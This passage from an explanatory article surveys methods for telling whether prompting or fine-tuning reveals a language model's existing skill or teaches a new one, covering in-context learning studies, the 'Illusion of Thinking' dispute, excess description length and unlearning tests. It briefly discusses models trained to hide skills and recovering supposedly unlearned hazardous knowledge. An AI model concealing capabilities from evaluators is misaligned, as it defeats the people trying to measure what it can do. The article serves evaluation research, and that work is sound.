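In-context learning is researchers' term for a model's use of examples in its prompt. Suppose a prompt contains sixteen film reviews, each labelled "positive" or "negative", and then a seventeenth without a label. The model may use the examples only to recognise that it should judge the reviewer's opinion, which it could already do. Or it may learn from the examples which reviews get which label.

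In *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022) gave the examples in prompts random labels, so a positive review might be labeled "negative". They tested six language models, with 774 million to 175 billion parameters, on up to 26 classification and multiple-choice datasets. Scores were generally no more than 5 percentage points lower with random labels than with correct ones, and in most cases the models still did much better than with no examples.

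Other changes to the examples lowered scores more. Replacing the example texts with unrelated sentences lowered several models' scores by 3 to 16 points. Models that predicted the label directly lost 5 to 16 points when random English words replaced the label names. Examples that no longer paired a text with a label were about as useful as no examples, or worse. Min and colleagues concluded that the models had learned these tasks in pretraining, and that the examples mainly showed the kind of text, the possible answers and the layout.

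Later experiments limited this conclusion. *Ground-Truth Labels Matter* (2022) found that the importance of correct labels depends on the set-up, including the model's size and the prompt's wordiness. *Larger language models do in-context learning differently* (2023) tested reversed labels instead of random ones, so that every positive review was labelled "negative". Small models ignored the reversal, but large ones could follow it, so the large models were evidently learning something from the pairs.

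Pan, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context*, measured recognition and learning separately on 16 classification datasets. To measure recognition, they used random labels, which leave nothing to learn from the pairs. To measure learning, they removed the task description and replaced each label with an arbitrary number, letter or symbol, so the model had to work out what each one stood for. Recognition was about as good in small models as in large ones, and more examples did not improve it. Learning improved with both model size and the number of examples. With sixteen examples, the largest GPT-3 and OPT models did as well with arbitrary labels as with real ones.

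Even then, the prompt supplied little of the skill. With two categories, there are only two ways to assign the symbols, so the examples need to convey just one bit of information. The ability to tell a good review from a bad one still comes from pretraining. Pan and colleagues acknowledge that what they call task learning might be an advanced form of task recognition. Wies, Levine and Shashua (2023), in *The Learnability of In-Context Learning*, reached a similar conclusion mathematically. They assumed that pretraining text is a mixture of many hidden tasks, and found that the examples then do more to identify the task than to teach it.

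More recent work supports the distinction. *Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning* (2025) examined attention heads, the model components that carry information from one part of the text to another. The heads that mattered for recognition focused on the labels in the examples and were often the same across tasks, while those that mattered for learning focused on the new question and varied more. *Randomly Sampled Language Reasoning Problems Elucidate Limitations of In-Context Learning* (2025) tested models on randomly generated artificial languages, where pretraining should help little. The models did worse than very simple statistical language models, which suggests that models of that time were weak at learning from the prompt alone.

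An experimenter can give the examples random labels as a control. If most of the improvement remains, the correct labels can't have taught the skill. If the improvement disappears, the result is ambiguous, because a large model may copy wrong labels even when it could have done the task, much as Codex copied bugs in its prompt.

Sometimes examples raise a model's score only because they make its answers easier to grade. In *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting*, Cheng, Pan and colleagues (2025) studied school mathematics problems for which the prompt told models to put the final answer in a box. Common grading programs took the last number in the response instead, so they marked some correct answers as wrong. Examples seemed to improve the models' mathematics because they led to responses that the programs could read. With corrected grading, eight worked examples gave recent models little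 or no advantage. Some weaker and older models, such as LLaMA2-7B, still improved, and the examples may have taught them steps that they couldn't easily produce themselves.

A single example can also make a large difference. Dwivedi and Soni (2026), in *When Does Few-Shot Prompting Help?*, asked models to sort news articles into four categories. One example raised the score of Llama 3.1 8B from 0.53 to 0.86, where 1 is perfect. One labelled article can hardly teach a model to tell business from sport, so the model must already have had most of that ability. But with eight examples, the score fell back to 0.55. An experimenter who tried only zero and eight examples would have missed nearly all of the improvement.

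### The "Illusion of Thinking" dispute

In June 2025, Apple researchers published *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025), which started a public argument over what a changed prompt can show. They gave puzzles to reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer. One puzzle was the Tower of Hanoi, whose shortest solution with n disks takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves. Five disks need 31 moves, eight need 255 and ten need 1,023. The models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, had to list every move. They did well with few disks, but their accuracy began to fall sharply at seven or eight and was almost zero at higher numbers. Near the point where accuracy fell, they also began to write less working, although they had plenty of room left. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that the models had failed to develop reasoning that generalises to complex problems.

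In *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a reply written largely by the AI model Claude Opus, Lawsen (2025) objected that the test confused the ability to reason with the willingness to write out a long answer. In one replication, a model stopped listing moves partway, writing that it did so "to avoid making this too long". A grader would score that as a failure, even if the model could have continued.

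So Lawsen used a new prompt to ask for a short computer program that would print the solution for 15 disks, instead of a list of moves. The full list has 32,767 moves. At about ten tokens a move, it would take more than 300,000 tokens, while Apple's limit was 64,000. The programs took fewer than 5,000 tokens, and nearly all of them were correct, though Lawsen acknowledges having run too few trials for a firm result.

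The programs show that the models could produce a correct general method. The models may not have worked it out themselves, since the puzzle is a standard programming exercise and the solution was probably in their training data. The programs also don't show that the models could carry out the method move by move. Lawsen's new prompt adds no information about the puzzle, but it sets an easier task, since even a human programmer would find a short program much easier to write than a list of 32,767 moves. The models' success on the easier task is weak evidence about why they failed the original one.

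The length of the answer can't explain the failures at eight disks either. A list of 255 moves takes about 2,550 tokens, and Lawsen estimates that the token limit would stop a model only at about 12 or 13 disks. Lawsen suggests that models stopped early because they misjudged how much room they had. In a revised version of their paper, Shojaee and colleagues removed the puzzles with more than 12 disks and replied that the models usually went wrong at around move 40 of 255. A choice to save space would not by itself explain an illegal move at that point.

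Small slips add up over a long answer, but a constant rate of slips doesn't fit the results well. A model that gets all 31 moves of the five-disk puzzle right 95% of the time would, at the same error rate, get all 255 moves of the eight-disk puzzle right about 66% of the time. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was nearly perfect with five disks, yet almost none of the solutions it tried in its working for eight or more disks were correct.

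*Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues, 2025) tested the length explanation by asking Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few moves at a time, starting each request from the current position. The model still failed consistently at about eight disks. This is limited evidence that shorter answers alone were not enough to prevent the failures, because the study tested a single model with ten trials for each number of disks.

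Shojaee and colleagues had also put a method for solving the puzzle in the prompt. Performance did not improve, and the models failed at about the same number of disks. Together with Lawsen's programs, this suggests that the models had trouble applying a method accurately over many moves, rather than lacking one. An improvement would have been poor evidence of a latent skill, since the method would help a person too.

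Outside help can overcome that weakness. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) describes MAKER, a system of several components built around language models, and reports that it solved the 20-disk puzzle in just over a million moves without an error. Because the whole system produced this result, it doesn't show that any single model could do the same with a better prompt. All these experiments used models from 2025 or earlier, and newer models may succeed where those failed.

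Lawsen's other objection was about a puzzle called River Crossing, in which actors and their agents have to cross a river in a small boat. No actor may be with someone else's agent unless the actor's own agent is there too. Apple had used a three-person boat with six or more pairs. That version has no solution, so failing it is not evidence of poor reasoning.

Shojaee and colleagues therefore limited the puzzle to five pairs. But they pointed out that their models mostly failed from three pairs onwards, and the three-pair puzzle can be solved in 11 crossings. Removing the impossible puzzles corrected the test but didn't explain the failures on solvable ones.

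Dellibarda Varela and colleagues used only solvable versions and found that Gemini 2.5 Pro could succeed with as many as 100 pairs. The largest puzzles used a boat for four, which makes them easier, so this success doesn't completely reverse Apple's result. The model had the most difficulty with four or five pairs and a boat for three. Apple had given three pairs a boat for two, and Gemini solved puzzles with a boat that size with little trouble. Apple's result for three pairs therefore seems to reflect the particular models it tested, or small differences between the prompts, and doesn't establish a limit on reasoning models in general.

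### The best of sixteen prompts

Researchers often try many prompts and report the best score. Even if all the prompts are equally good, one will score highest by luck and appear to have brought out a hidden ability.

Suppose a model's true accuracy is 50% and the test has 100 questions. The standard error, which measures how far a score typically strays from the true accuracy, is

√(0.5 × 0.5 / 100) = 0.05

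or 5 percentage points. Now suppose the researcher tries 16 equally good prompts and each gets an independent score. The highest of 16 draws from a bell curve is, on average, about 1.77 standard errors above the centre. The best prompt will therefore score about 59%, an apparent gain of 9 points from a change that did nothing.

A longer test reduces the problem, and trying more prompts makes it worse:

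| Equally good prompts tried | Average lucky gain, 100 questions | Average lucky gain, 400 questions |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 points | 1 point |
| 4 | 5 points | 3 points |
| 16 | 9 points | 4 points |
| 64 | 12 points | 6 points |

Researchers usually test every prompt on the same questions, some of which are hard whatever the wording. The prompts' scores therefore tend to rise and fall together, which makes chance differences between them smaller. With a correlation of 0.5 between the scores, the average lucky gain from 16 prompts on 100 questions falls from about 9 points to about 6, which is still easy to mistake for a real improvement.

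The remedy is to choose the prompt on one set of questions and score it on another. In the example, the winning prompt would average about 50% on the new questions, and the gain would disappear. The original prompt should also be tested on the new questions, in case they are easier. The second set also has to be large enough to detect a real gain. With 100 questions, the difference between two independent scores has a standard error of about 7 points, so a real gain of 5 points could easily go unnoticed.

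Repeated runs help with other kinds of luck, such as random word choice or unusually helpful or misleading examples in a few-shot prompt. Dwivedi and Soni removed the randomness in the model's output by setting the temperature to zero, but they used only one set of examples for each number of examples. Their error estimates cover the choice of test articles but not the choice of examples, so Llama 3.1 8B's poor score with eight examples may partly reflect those particular eight.

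*In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors* (2026) has a better design for this purpose. For each task, setting and number of examples, it uses ten different sets of examples and reports both the average score and the spread. It takes only one response per question for each set, so the spread combines variation due to the choice of examples with random variation in the model's output. Taking several responses per question for each set would separate the two.

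Choosing the best of several prompts can inflate a score, but it gives the model little information about the correct answers. A choice among 16 prompts conveys at most four bits, because four yes-or-no questions are enough to identify one option out of 16. If the gain holds up on new questions, and the winning prompt contains nothing that would help a person do the task, the most likely explanation is that the model already had the skill but wasn't using it.

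## How much information did the fine-tuning supply?

A choice among 16 prompts supplies at most four bits of information, but fine-tuning can supply far more, so it helps to estimate how much the model learned from the examples. If a skill takes thousands of bits to describe and the training supplied ten, the model must already have had nearly all of the skill.

Suppose a model translates Latin badly and improves after fine-tuning. If it had been missing 500 words, and had to pick the meaning of each from about 1,000 possibilities, learning each word would take about 10 bits and learning all 500 would take about 5,000. The fine-tuning could have taught the model those words if it supplied 5,000 bits, but not if it supplied only 50.

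In *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026) turned this idea into a measure called excess description length (EDL), which researchers can calculate from an ordinary training run.

### Loss as the length of a message

In supervised fine-tuning, the model receives a question and assigns some probability to the correct answer. Its loss on that example measures how badly it predicted the answer:

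loss = −log₂(probability of the correct answer)

A probability of 1/2 gives a loss of 1 bit, 1/8 gives 3 bits, and 1 gives 0. The loss is also the length of the message needed to tell someone the answer, if both people build their code from the model's predictions. An efficient code gives likelier answers shorter messages, just as Morse code gives the common letter E a single dot.

Donoway and colleagues explain the measure with two people, Alice and Bob. Alice has a hundred questions with their answers, and Bob has only the questions. They have identical copies of a model and have agreed exactly how to train it. Alice sends the first answer in a code based on the model's predictions. Bob decodes it, and both of them train their copies on it. The copies are still identical, so Alice can send the next answer in a code based on the new predictions. They repeat this for the remaining answers.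 At the end, Bob has the same fine-tuned model as Alice, although Alice never sent any weights. The total length of the messages is the sum of the losses, each measured just before the model trained on that example.

Some of those bits are no use for new questions. A sentence can have several good translations, so even an excellent model can't predict exactly which one an example will contain. EDL therefore subtracts the bits that the finished model would still need for the same number of new examples:

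EDL = (ℓ₁ + ℓ₂ + … + ℓₙ) − n × L_test

Here n is the number of examples, ℓ₁ is the loss on the first example before any training, ℓ₂ is the loss on the second after training on the first, and so on. L_test is the finished model's average loss on similar examples it did not train on. The result estimates how much the model learned from the examples that also helps it with new ones.

Developers often train on the same examples several times. Only the first pass counts toward the sum, because Bob has all the answers after that. L_test, however, comes from the model at the end of training.

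Two hypothetical models each train on 100 examples and finish with a test loss of 0.3 bits. The fast learner has a loss of 3.0 bits on its first example and 0.3 on each of the other 99, which adds up to 3.0 + 29.7 = 32.7 bits. Subtracting 100 × 0.3 = 30 bits leaves an EDL of 2.7 bits. The slow learner's loss falls steadily from 3.0 to 0.3 over the 100 examples, so it averages 1.65 bits and adds up to 165 bits. Subtracting the same 30 bits leaves an EDL of 135 bits.

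Both models improved by the same amount, and comparing them before and after training would not tell them apart. But the fast learner got all of its improvement from one example, so it probably had the skill already and only needed to be shown what to do. The slow learner absorbed fifty times as much information, as we would expect if it was learning the skill during the experiment.

An EDL as small as 2.7 bits is hard to measure. If the losses on individual examples typically vary by half a bit, their sum over a hundred examples will vary by about 5 bits from one set to another. Donoway and colleagues recommend reporting this uncertainty, especially for small datasets. Averaging over several training runs reduces it.

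### Different kinds of learning

Donoway and colleagues use simplified examples, or toy models, to work out what EDL should look like in different situations.

If a dataset has four-option questions with random answers, a model can do no better than give each option a probability of 1/4, which takes 2 bits per answer. Encoding a hundred answers takes 200 bits, and the finished model would still need 200 bits for a hundred new ones, so the EDL is zero. With enough passes the model could memorise the training answers, but this wouldn't help it with new questions. If memorising made its predictions worse, the EDL would be negative. A large EDL therefore can't come from effort or memorisation alone.

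At the other extreme, one example can settle how to answer every question. "What is 2 + 2?" could be answered with "4", "a simple addition problem" or "2 × 2". If a model gives each kind of answer a probability of 1/3, an example with the answer "4" supplies only about 1.6 bits, yet it establishes that the model should work out every later sum. The example doesn't show how to add, so the model must already know how.

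A single yes-or-no answer can carry more than one bit if it is surprising enough. Suppose a model assigns equal probability to eight rules, and only one of them predicts "yes" for a certain question. A "yes" then carries 3 bits and eliminates seven rules. The average can't exceed one bit, because the likelier answer, "no", carries only about 0.2 bits. One passage in the paper suggests that the average can exceed the information in the answer, which is mathematically impossible. The limit in the paper's formal result is correct.

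Many skills require more information to learn because they consist of many separate pieces. Suppose a model has to learn 100 facts, and each training example contains one of them at random. Its loss is 3.0 bits on a fact it hasn't seen and 0.3 on one it has. The table compares this model with the fast learner, using a separate training run for each number of examples. All figures are in bits.

| Examples | Fast learner: EDL | Fast learner: EDL per example | 100 facts: EDL | 100 facts: EDL per example | 100 facts: final test loss |
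|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.7 | 0.27 | 1.4 | 0.14 | 2.7 |
| 100 | 2.7 | 0.027 | 72 | 0.72 | 1.3 |
| 200 | 2.7 | 0.014 | 161 | 0.81 | 0.7 |
| 1,000 | 2.7 | 0.003 | 270 | 0.27 | 0.3 |

The fast learner's EDL per example falls from the start, because every example after the first is redundant. EDL per example for the model that has to learn the facts rises to a peak at about 180 examples, then falls as repeats become more common. Donoway and colleagues treat the early rise as a sign of teaching.

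With only ten examples, the model learning the facts has the lower EDL of the two because it has learned almost nothing that helps with new questions. Its test loss is still 2.7. A low EDL is evidence of a latent skill only if the model has also improved a lot.

EDL can also be low because a skill matters for only a few of the test questions. A rule that lowers the loss by 2 bits on 5% of questions lowers the average test loss by only 0.1 bits. If a researcher mixes a few dangerous chemistry questions into a large set of ordinary ones, fine-tuning could teach the model the chemistry and hardly change the overall EDL, so the chemistry questions need to be measured separately.

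### Learning the format before the skill

During fine-tuning, a model usually learns the answer format before it learns anything harder. A model that has learned only the format can therefore appear to have had a latent skill.

Suppose every answer in the training data begins with the same phrase. The phrase takes 12 bits to encode at first, and the rest of the answer takes 3. The model learns the phrase after one example but never gets better at the problems. Its loss falls from 15 bits to 3, and its EDL stays at 12 bits however many examples follow. EDL per example therefore falls steadily as examples are added, just as it does for a latent skill.

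If the model starts to learn the skill later, EDL per example can fall at first and then rise, so a researcher who stopped too early would see only the fall.

Donoway and colleagues recommend counting the loss only on the part of the output that contains the answer. In this example, that reduces the EDL from 12 bits to zero. Researchers can also teach the format before they start counting, through clear instructions or a few examples in the prompt.

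Sometimes the format was the only problem, as with the boxed mathematics answers that grading programs misread. In such cases the model already had the skill, and a grader that ignored layout would have marked its answers correct before the fine-tuning.

### Testing the measure on real models

*Bits That Count*, a companion study that appeared at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2026, tested these predictions on models including Llama 3 (1 to 8 billion parameters), Qwen2.5 (1.5 to 14 billion) and TinyStories-1B. The tasks included arithmetic, reading comprehension, science questions, following instructions and multi-step reasoning.

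Donoway and colleagues report that EDL per token fell steadily with more data when the model already had the skill, but rose at first when the model had to learn it. In many cases, a few bits from a single example were enough to bring a model to a large fraction of its best performance. When the researchers shuffled the answers, EDL fell almost to zero, so the training process alone was not producing the bits.

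These curves would prove little if the researchers had judged which skills were latent by how fast the models learned them. In the most important experiment, they instead changed what a model knew. Before training the model on a task it had to learn, they taught it a skill that the task requires. For example, they taught it multiplication using problems written with the operator symbol. Learning the task then took roughly 10 to 100 times less information, and the curve changed from the kind associated with teaching to the kind associated with elicitation.

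This is good evidence that EDL responds to what a model already knows, and not just to the task or the training procedure. It is weaker evidence that a low EDL means the whole skill was present. Someone who speaks French will learn Italian faster than someone who doesn't, but that doesn't mean they could already speak Italian. A model that has part of a skill may need only a few more bits to learn the rest, and the missing part could still be what stopped it from doing the task.

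The study also measured how much information a small adapter, such as a LoRA, can absorb before it does worse than fine-tuning all the weights. The limit was about 0.01 to 0.1 bits per trained parameter for latent skills and more than 1 bit for new skills. The 65,536-parameter correction described earlier would therefore reach its limit at about 655 to 6,550 bits for a latent skill, but only above 65,536 bits for a new one.

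The limit for new skills is close to other estimates of how much a parameter can store. Allen-Zhu and Li (2025), in *Physics of Language Models*, found that language models can store about 2 bits of factual knowledge per parameter. Tan, Du and Feng (2026), in *How Many Bits Can an Adapter Write?*, measured a couple of bits per trained parameter in LoRA adapters.

The lower limit is harder to explain. If a parameter can hold more than 1 bit when a model is learning something new, an adapter holding 0.1 bits per parameter can't have run out of capacity. Perhaps redirecting a model toward a skill it already has takes small changes in many places that together contain little information. Donoway and colleagues say the theoretical basis for the thresholds is still an open question, so it is better to treat the thresholds as measurements from these experiments than as a general test for latent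 skills.

### Training only a few parameters

A simpler way to limit how much fine-tuning can teach a model is to let it change very few parameters. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models*, a 2025 paper, reports that training 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters recovered up to half of the performance gap between the original model and a fully fine-tuned one. Recovering 95% of the gap took thousands to tens of thousands of parameters. The pattern held across tasks, model sizes and model families.

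If each parameter takes 16 bits to store, a hundred parameters can hold at most 200 bytes, about two or three sentences of plain text. That could hold an instruction or a short rule, but not much about a subject the model had not been trained on. However, the fine-tuning recovered half the gap at best, and many of the recoveries were smaller.

*Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2026) used still fewer. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, by adjusting 13 numbers that control a fixed set of changes throughout the model. Reinforcement learning raised its score from 76% to 91%. The 13 numbers take up 26 bytes, or 208 bits, which is far too little information to teach a model arithmetic from scratch.

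Morris and colleagues suggest that the model already had the knowledge and only its style had to change, perhaps toward longer answers. This is more plausible given a baseline their paper takes from a different study, in which the same model scores 88.2% on GSM8K without fine-tuning. Much of the apparent improvement may therefore depend on how researchers set up the test, and a better prompt might have produced it without any training. Morris and colleagues also note that Qwen models may have seen similar problems during pretraining, and that their results cover only mathematics.

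The number of parameters needed depends heavily on the training method. Supervised fine-tuning on worked solutions raised the score to only 83% with 13 parameters and 84% with 120, while reinforcement learning reached 95% with 120. Morris and colleagues think this is because supervised fine-tuning makes the model imitate everything in a solution, including its wording, while a reward indicates only whether an attempt succeeded. A researcher who tried only supervised fine-tuning could conclude that the model needed a large update to learn the skill, even though a tiny one was enough with reinforcement learning.

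We also can't tell from the training method alone whether fine-tuning taught the model a skill or brought out one it already had. Li and Liu (2026) point out in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* that supervised examples can pass on behaviour the model would not have produced by itself, while reinforcement learning may only make existing behaviour more common.

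### Comparing prompts, examples and weights

EDL measures fine-tuning, but researchers may also want to know whether a prompt supplied more information than a few training examples did. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues, 2026) measures both on one scale. Its measure, task complexity, is the length in bits of the shortest program that gets a given model to a given score. The program can contain a prompt, a compressed set of training examples or adapter weights.

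On GSM8K, the pretrained models scored between 2.6% and 29.6% without help. A program of 4,358 bits, about 545 characters of plain text, raised the largest model, Olmo3-32B, to 72.2%. Prompts gave the best results for the shortest programs, small sets of training examples for medium ones, and adapters for the longest.

The number of bits needed also depended on earlier training. The pretrained Olmo3-7B needed about 5 million bits to reach its best score on GSM8K. After post-training, which turns a base model into an assistant, increasing the program length beyond about 10,000 bits made little difference to the score. This could be because post-training makes existing skills easier to reach. But Olmo3's post-training data included the GSM8K training problems, so post-training may have taught the model some of what it needed for this test.

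Task complexity doesn't count the work that went into finding the program. Morris and colleagues' 13 numbers make a very short program, but their training used 90,000 graded attempts (four at each of 7,500 problems, in each of three passes). The measure gives only an upper limit, because nobody can rule out a shorter program. There is also no agreed number of bits below which a change counts as bringing out a skill. Vergara-Browne and colleagues found no principled threshold and did not choose one.

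### Where the count can mislead

A model can be unable to do a task because it lacks only a few bits of information. Suppose it has everything it needs to open a safe except the four-digit code. There are 10,000 possible codes, so learning the right one takes about 13.3 bits. The model could open the safe after one exposure to the code, and its EDL would be tiny, but it couldn't have opened the safe before. Similarly, a model might lack only the 3 bits needed to pick the right one of eight chemicals for a dangerous procedure. Tests on facts that were not in the training data can help catch such cases.

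A few well-chosen bits of outside information can make a large difference. In *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026), a small model improves its answer by asking a stronger model ten yes-or-no questions, and each reply conveys exactly one bit. The paper reports that this recovered between 23% and 72% of the gap between a small and a large model on standard tests. The small model must have been close to many of the right answers, but it needed the stronger model's knowledge to reach them. Fine-tuning can't tailor its help to each question, because the same weight changes have to work for all of them.

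The opposite mistake is also possible when a skill is present but strongly suppressed. A model trained to hide a skill, like those in *The Elicitation Game* (Hofstätter, Van Der Weij and colleagues, 2025), might give the correct answer a probability of one in a million, so its loss would start at about 20 bits. If that loss fell steadily to 0.3 over 50 examples, the EDL would be about 490 bits, more than three times that of the slow learner above. Most of those bits would go toward undoing the suppression, but a researcher could easily mistake them for information that taught the model the skill.

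EDL also depends on how the researcher trains the model. The fast learner had an EDL of 2.7 bits because it trained on one example at a time. Developers usually train on batches, and the model predicts every answer in a batch before it learns from any of them. With batches of ten, the fast learner would have a loss of 3.0 on ten examples instead of one, and its EDL would be 27 bits. With all 100 examples in a single batch, its EDL would be 270 bits, twice the slow learner's, even if that one update brought the loss down to 0.3. A low learning rate can also raise EDL because it makes each update smaller.

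Donoway and colleagues see this dependence as an advantage, since training methods differ in how efficiently they extract information. That is reasonable when measuring how much information a model absorbed in a particular training run, but it is a problem when trying to determine what the model could do beforehand. At the least, researchers have to keep the training method fixed when they compare models. It would also help to run the same procedure on one model known to have the skill and another known to lack it, but such models may not exist for a new or dangerous skill.

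The count also leaves out the questions, which Bob has from the start. If the questions contain useful information, such as a passage from a textbook, the model might learn from it without adding to the EDL. Researchers therefore have to check both the questions and the answers for the missing knowledge.

Better predictions don't always mean better performance either. *Scale-Dependent Elicitation of Reasoning in LLMs* describes fine-tuning Qwen2.5 models on 29 examples of written reasoning from DeepSeek-R1. The model with 32 billion parameters became much better at reasoning tasks. The models with 1.5 and 7 billion improved little or got worse, even though their loss on new examples fell. They had become better at predicting the reasoning text, perhaps by picking up its style. A researcher using EDL would count that as useful learning unless they scored only the final answers.

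So far, EDL covers only supervised fine-tuning. In reinforcement learning the model writes its own attempts, so there are no fixed answers for Alice to send. Researchers can still put an upper limit on how much information the training could have supplied by counting the bits in the weights it changed, as with the 208 bits in Morris and colleagues' experiment. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) uses the same kind of tiny update to calculate guarantees about how well a trained model will do on new problems, but those guarantees don't establish whether the model had the skill before training.

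Even a perfect measurement of EDL would not show why a latent skill stayed hidden. One model may fail because it doesn't know which format to use, another because it continues the question instead of answering it, and another because its training taught it to refuse. In each case, a single example might fix the failure by supplying about 3 bits. Only the model that refuses is unwilling in any useful sense, but its EDL would be the same as the others'.

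## Which held-out tests separate revealing a skill from teaching it?

A low bit count can't rule out teaching, because 13 bits are enough to teach a model the code to a safe. Researchers can rule it out with a held-out test whose answers the training could not have supplied. Suppose they fine-tune a model on the codes to some safes and then ask it for the codes to others. If the codes are unrelated, no amount of training on the first set could supply the second, so a model that gets the second set right must have stored those codes before the fine-tuning.

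Researchers usually test a fine-tuned model on held-out questions, which were not among the training examples, so the model can't score well by repeating memorised answers. But the model may still have learned something from the examples that helps with every question on the test.

### A small dose of a harder test

By 2019, researchers had built many tests that people found easy and language models often failed. Liu, Schwartz and Smith (2019), in *Inoculation by Fine-Tuning*, wanted to know whether these failures came from the models or from gaps in their training data. They fine-tuned each model on a few examples from a harder test, much as a vaccine exposes a patient to a little of a pathogen. Then they scored it on other questions from the harder test and on the original, easier test. They interpreted the results as follows:

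| Score on the harder test | Score on the original test | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| Rises close to the original score | Stays high | The original training data lacked variety, and the model can handle the harder questions |
| Stays low | Stays high | The model has a more basic weakness |
| Rises or stays low | Falls | The two tests conflict, perhaps because one has quirks that the other lacks |

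Five of the harder tests asked a model whether a second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither. One test added "and true is true" to the end of each pair's second sentence, and another added "and false is not true". These endings don't affect the right answer, but they lowered the models' scores. After training on 100 examples, a model called ESIM had closed more than 90% of the gap on both tests, and its original score stayed high. Those examples amounted to less than 0.03% of its original training data.

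ESIM could probably already compare sentences, since a hundred examples can hardly teach a model to do that but can teach it to ignore a stock phrase. A different meaningless phrase might still have caused it to make mistakes. The held-out questions couldn't test for this because they all used the phrase from the training examples.

Fine-tuning helped much less on two other tests, one with spelling mistakes and one with very long first sentences. A version of ESIM that also processed individual letters did no better on the misspellings. On the long sentences, ESIM had started only 2.5 points below its original score, so it had little to gain.

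### When a quirk explains the gain

The fifth test seemed to require arithmetic. One question paired "Tim has 350 pounds of cement in 100, 50, and 25 pound bags" with the claim that he has less than 750 pounds. ESIM closed the whole gap after 100 examples, and a second model closed it after 750. Anyone looking only at this test might have concluded that both models had a latent ability to reason about numbers.

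But their scores on the original test fell substantially, and Liu and colleagues found a likely reason. Three rules answer 82% of the 7,596 questions without any arithmetic:

- If neither sentence contains "more than" or "less than", answer "contradicts".
- If the second sentence contains either phrase, answer "neither".
- If only the first sentence does, answer "follows".

A model can learn rules like these from a few examples. The rules work on held-out questions from the same test because the test's builders gave all the questions the same pattern. They don't work on ordinary sentences, which would explain why the original scores fell.

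Liu and colleagues suspected a similar shortcut in a reading test called Adversarial SQuAD. It uses the Wikipedia passages and questions from SQuAD but adds a misleading sentence to the end of each passage. Fine-tuning on 400 examples closed more than 60% of the gap between one model's scores on the two tests and lowered its SQuAD score by 7%. The model may have learned to read more carefully or just to ignore the last sentence.

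*Improving QA Model Performance with Cartographic Inoculation* (Chen and Tanrikulu, 2024) tested this by shuffling the sentences in each passage, so that the misleading one could appear anywhere. The paper also added TriviaQA, a separate set of trivia questions. The table shows the percentage of questions the model answered exactly right before and after fine-tuning on 700 randomly chosen examples.

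| Test | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original SQuAD | 78.5 | 76.4 | −2.1 |
| Misleading sentence at the end | 63.6 | 74.6 | +11.0 |
| Same passages, sentences shuffled | 61.6 | 67.0 | +5.4 |
| TriviaQA | 42.4 | 40.5 | −1.9 |

Shuffling the sentences, so that position no longer identified the misleading one, removed about half of the gain. A more selective method, which fine-tuned on the 500 examples where the model's accuracy varied most during training, produced larger gains, but shuffling again removed about half. Chen and Tanrikulu take the remaining half as evidence that the model had learned more than a trick about position. That is plausible, but they don't mention removing the training examples from the 1,787 test questions. The model may have remembered some answers, which shuffling would not have prevented.

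### Gains at the expense of the original test

*Is My Model Using the Right Evidence?* (Gupta, Bhat and colleagues, 2021) applied the same method to statements about tables. The model, RoBERTa, had to decide whether a table supports a statement, contradicts it, or does neither. For example, a table that gives the release date of the album *Breakfast in America* as 29 March 1979 contradicts the statement that the album came out at the end of 1979. The researchers then changed details in the statements so that the right answer switched between "supports" and "contradicts".

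RoBERTa got 51.5% of these altered statements right. Fine-tuning on 100 altered examples raised this to 57.9% but lowered its score on the main original test from 74.9% to 67.4%. Using 200 or 300 examples didn't help. When Gupta and colleagues altered the tables instead of the statements, fine-tuning on 300 examples raised the score from 44.0% to 52.1%, but the score on the main original test fell to 67.3%. They concluded that the model had been relying on quirks of the original data.

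Some of the loss may simply come from the model learning to answer "neither" less often, because that was never the right answer for the altered statements used in fine-tuning. In the first experiment, the model's score on the unaltered versions of the same statements, which also exclude "neither", barely changed, from 68.9% to 68.1%, so most of the fall on the full test probably came from statements where "neither" was correct. This can't explain the whole result for altered tables, where the score also fell on statements with other correct answers, from 72.0% to 66.1% after 100 examples.

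Liu and colleagues warned that if nearly all the fine-tuning examples have the same answer, a model can learn to give that answer every time. A falling score on the original test is a good reason to distrust a gain, but researchers still need to check which answers changed.

### Testing on facts that the training could not teach

A stronger design comes from research on unlearning, which tries to remove particular knowledge, such as information about biological weapons, from a trained model without retraining it from scratch. Afterwards, the model fails questions about the subject, but it may still contain the knowledge.

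Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, define removal mathematically. The World Health Organization dates from 1948. If it had instead dated from 1949, a model that had truly lost this fact should have the same weights, apart from the random variation in any training run. In symbols,

I(U(θ); Y) = 0

where θ stands for the original weights, U(θ) for the weights after unlearning, and Y for the correct answer. I is mutual information, the number of bits that one quantity reveals about another. The definition applies only to facts that nobody could guess from general knowledge.

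Nobody can calculate this number directly for a large model, so Deeb and Roger estimate it with an experiment:

1. Collect facts that the model knows and that reveal almost nothing about one another.
2. Apply unlearning to all of them.
3. Fine-tune the model on some of the facts, which they call T.
4. Test it on the rest, which they call V.

One of their datasets lists twentieth-century events and the years they happened. For example, Juan Carlos I became King of Spain in 1975, and Pac-Man came out in 1980. Learning the first date doesn't help you work out the second. But if unlearning only gave the model a general tendency to withhold such dates, fine-tuning on some of them might reverse that tendency for all of them.

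In their main experiments, the model was Llama 3 8B, T had 628 facts and V had 157. They tried three unlearning methods. One trains the model to make the correct text less likely, another disrupts its internal activity when the subject comes up, and the third trains it on wrong answers. They measured the result as

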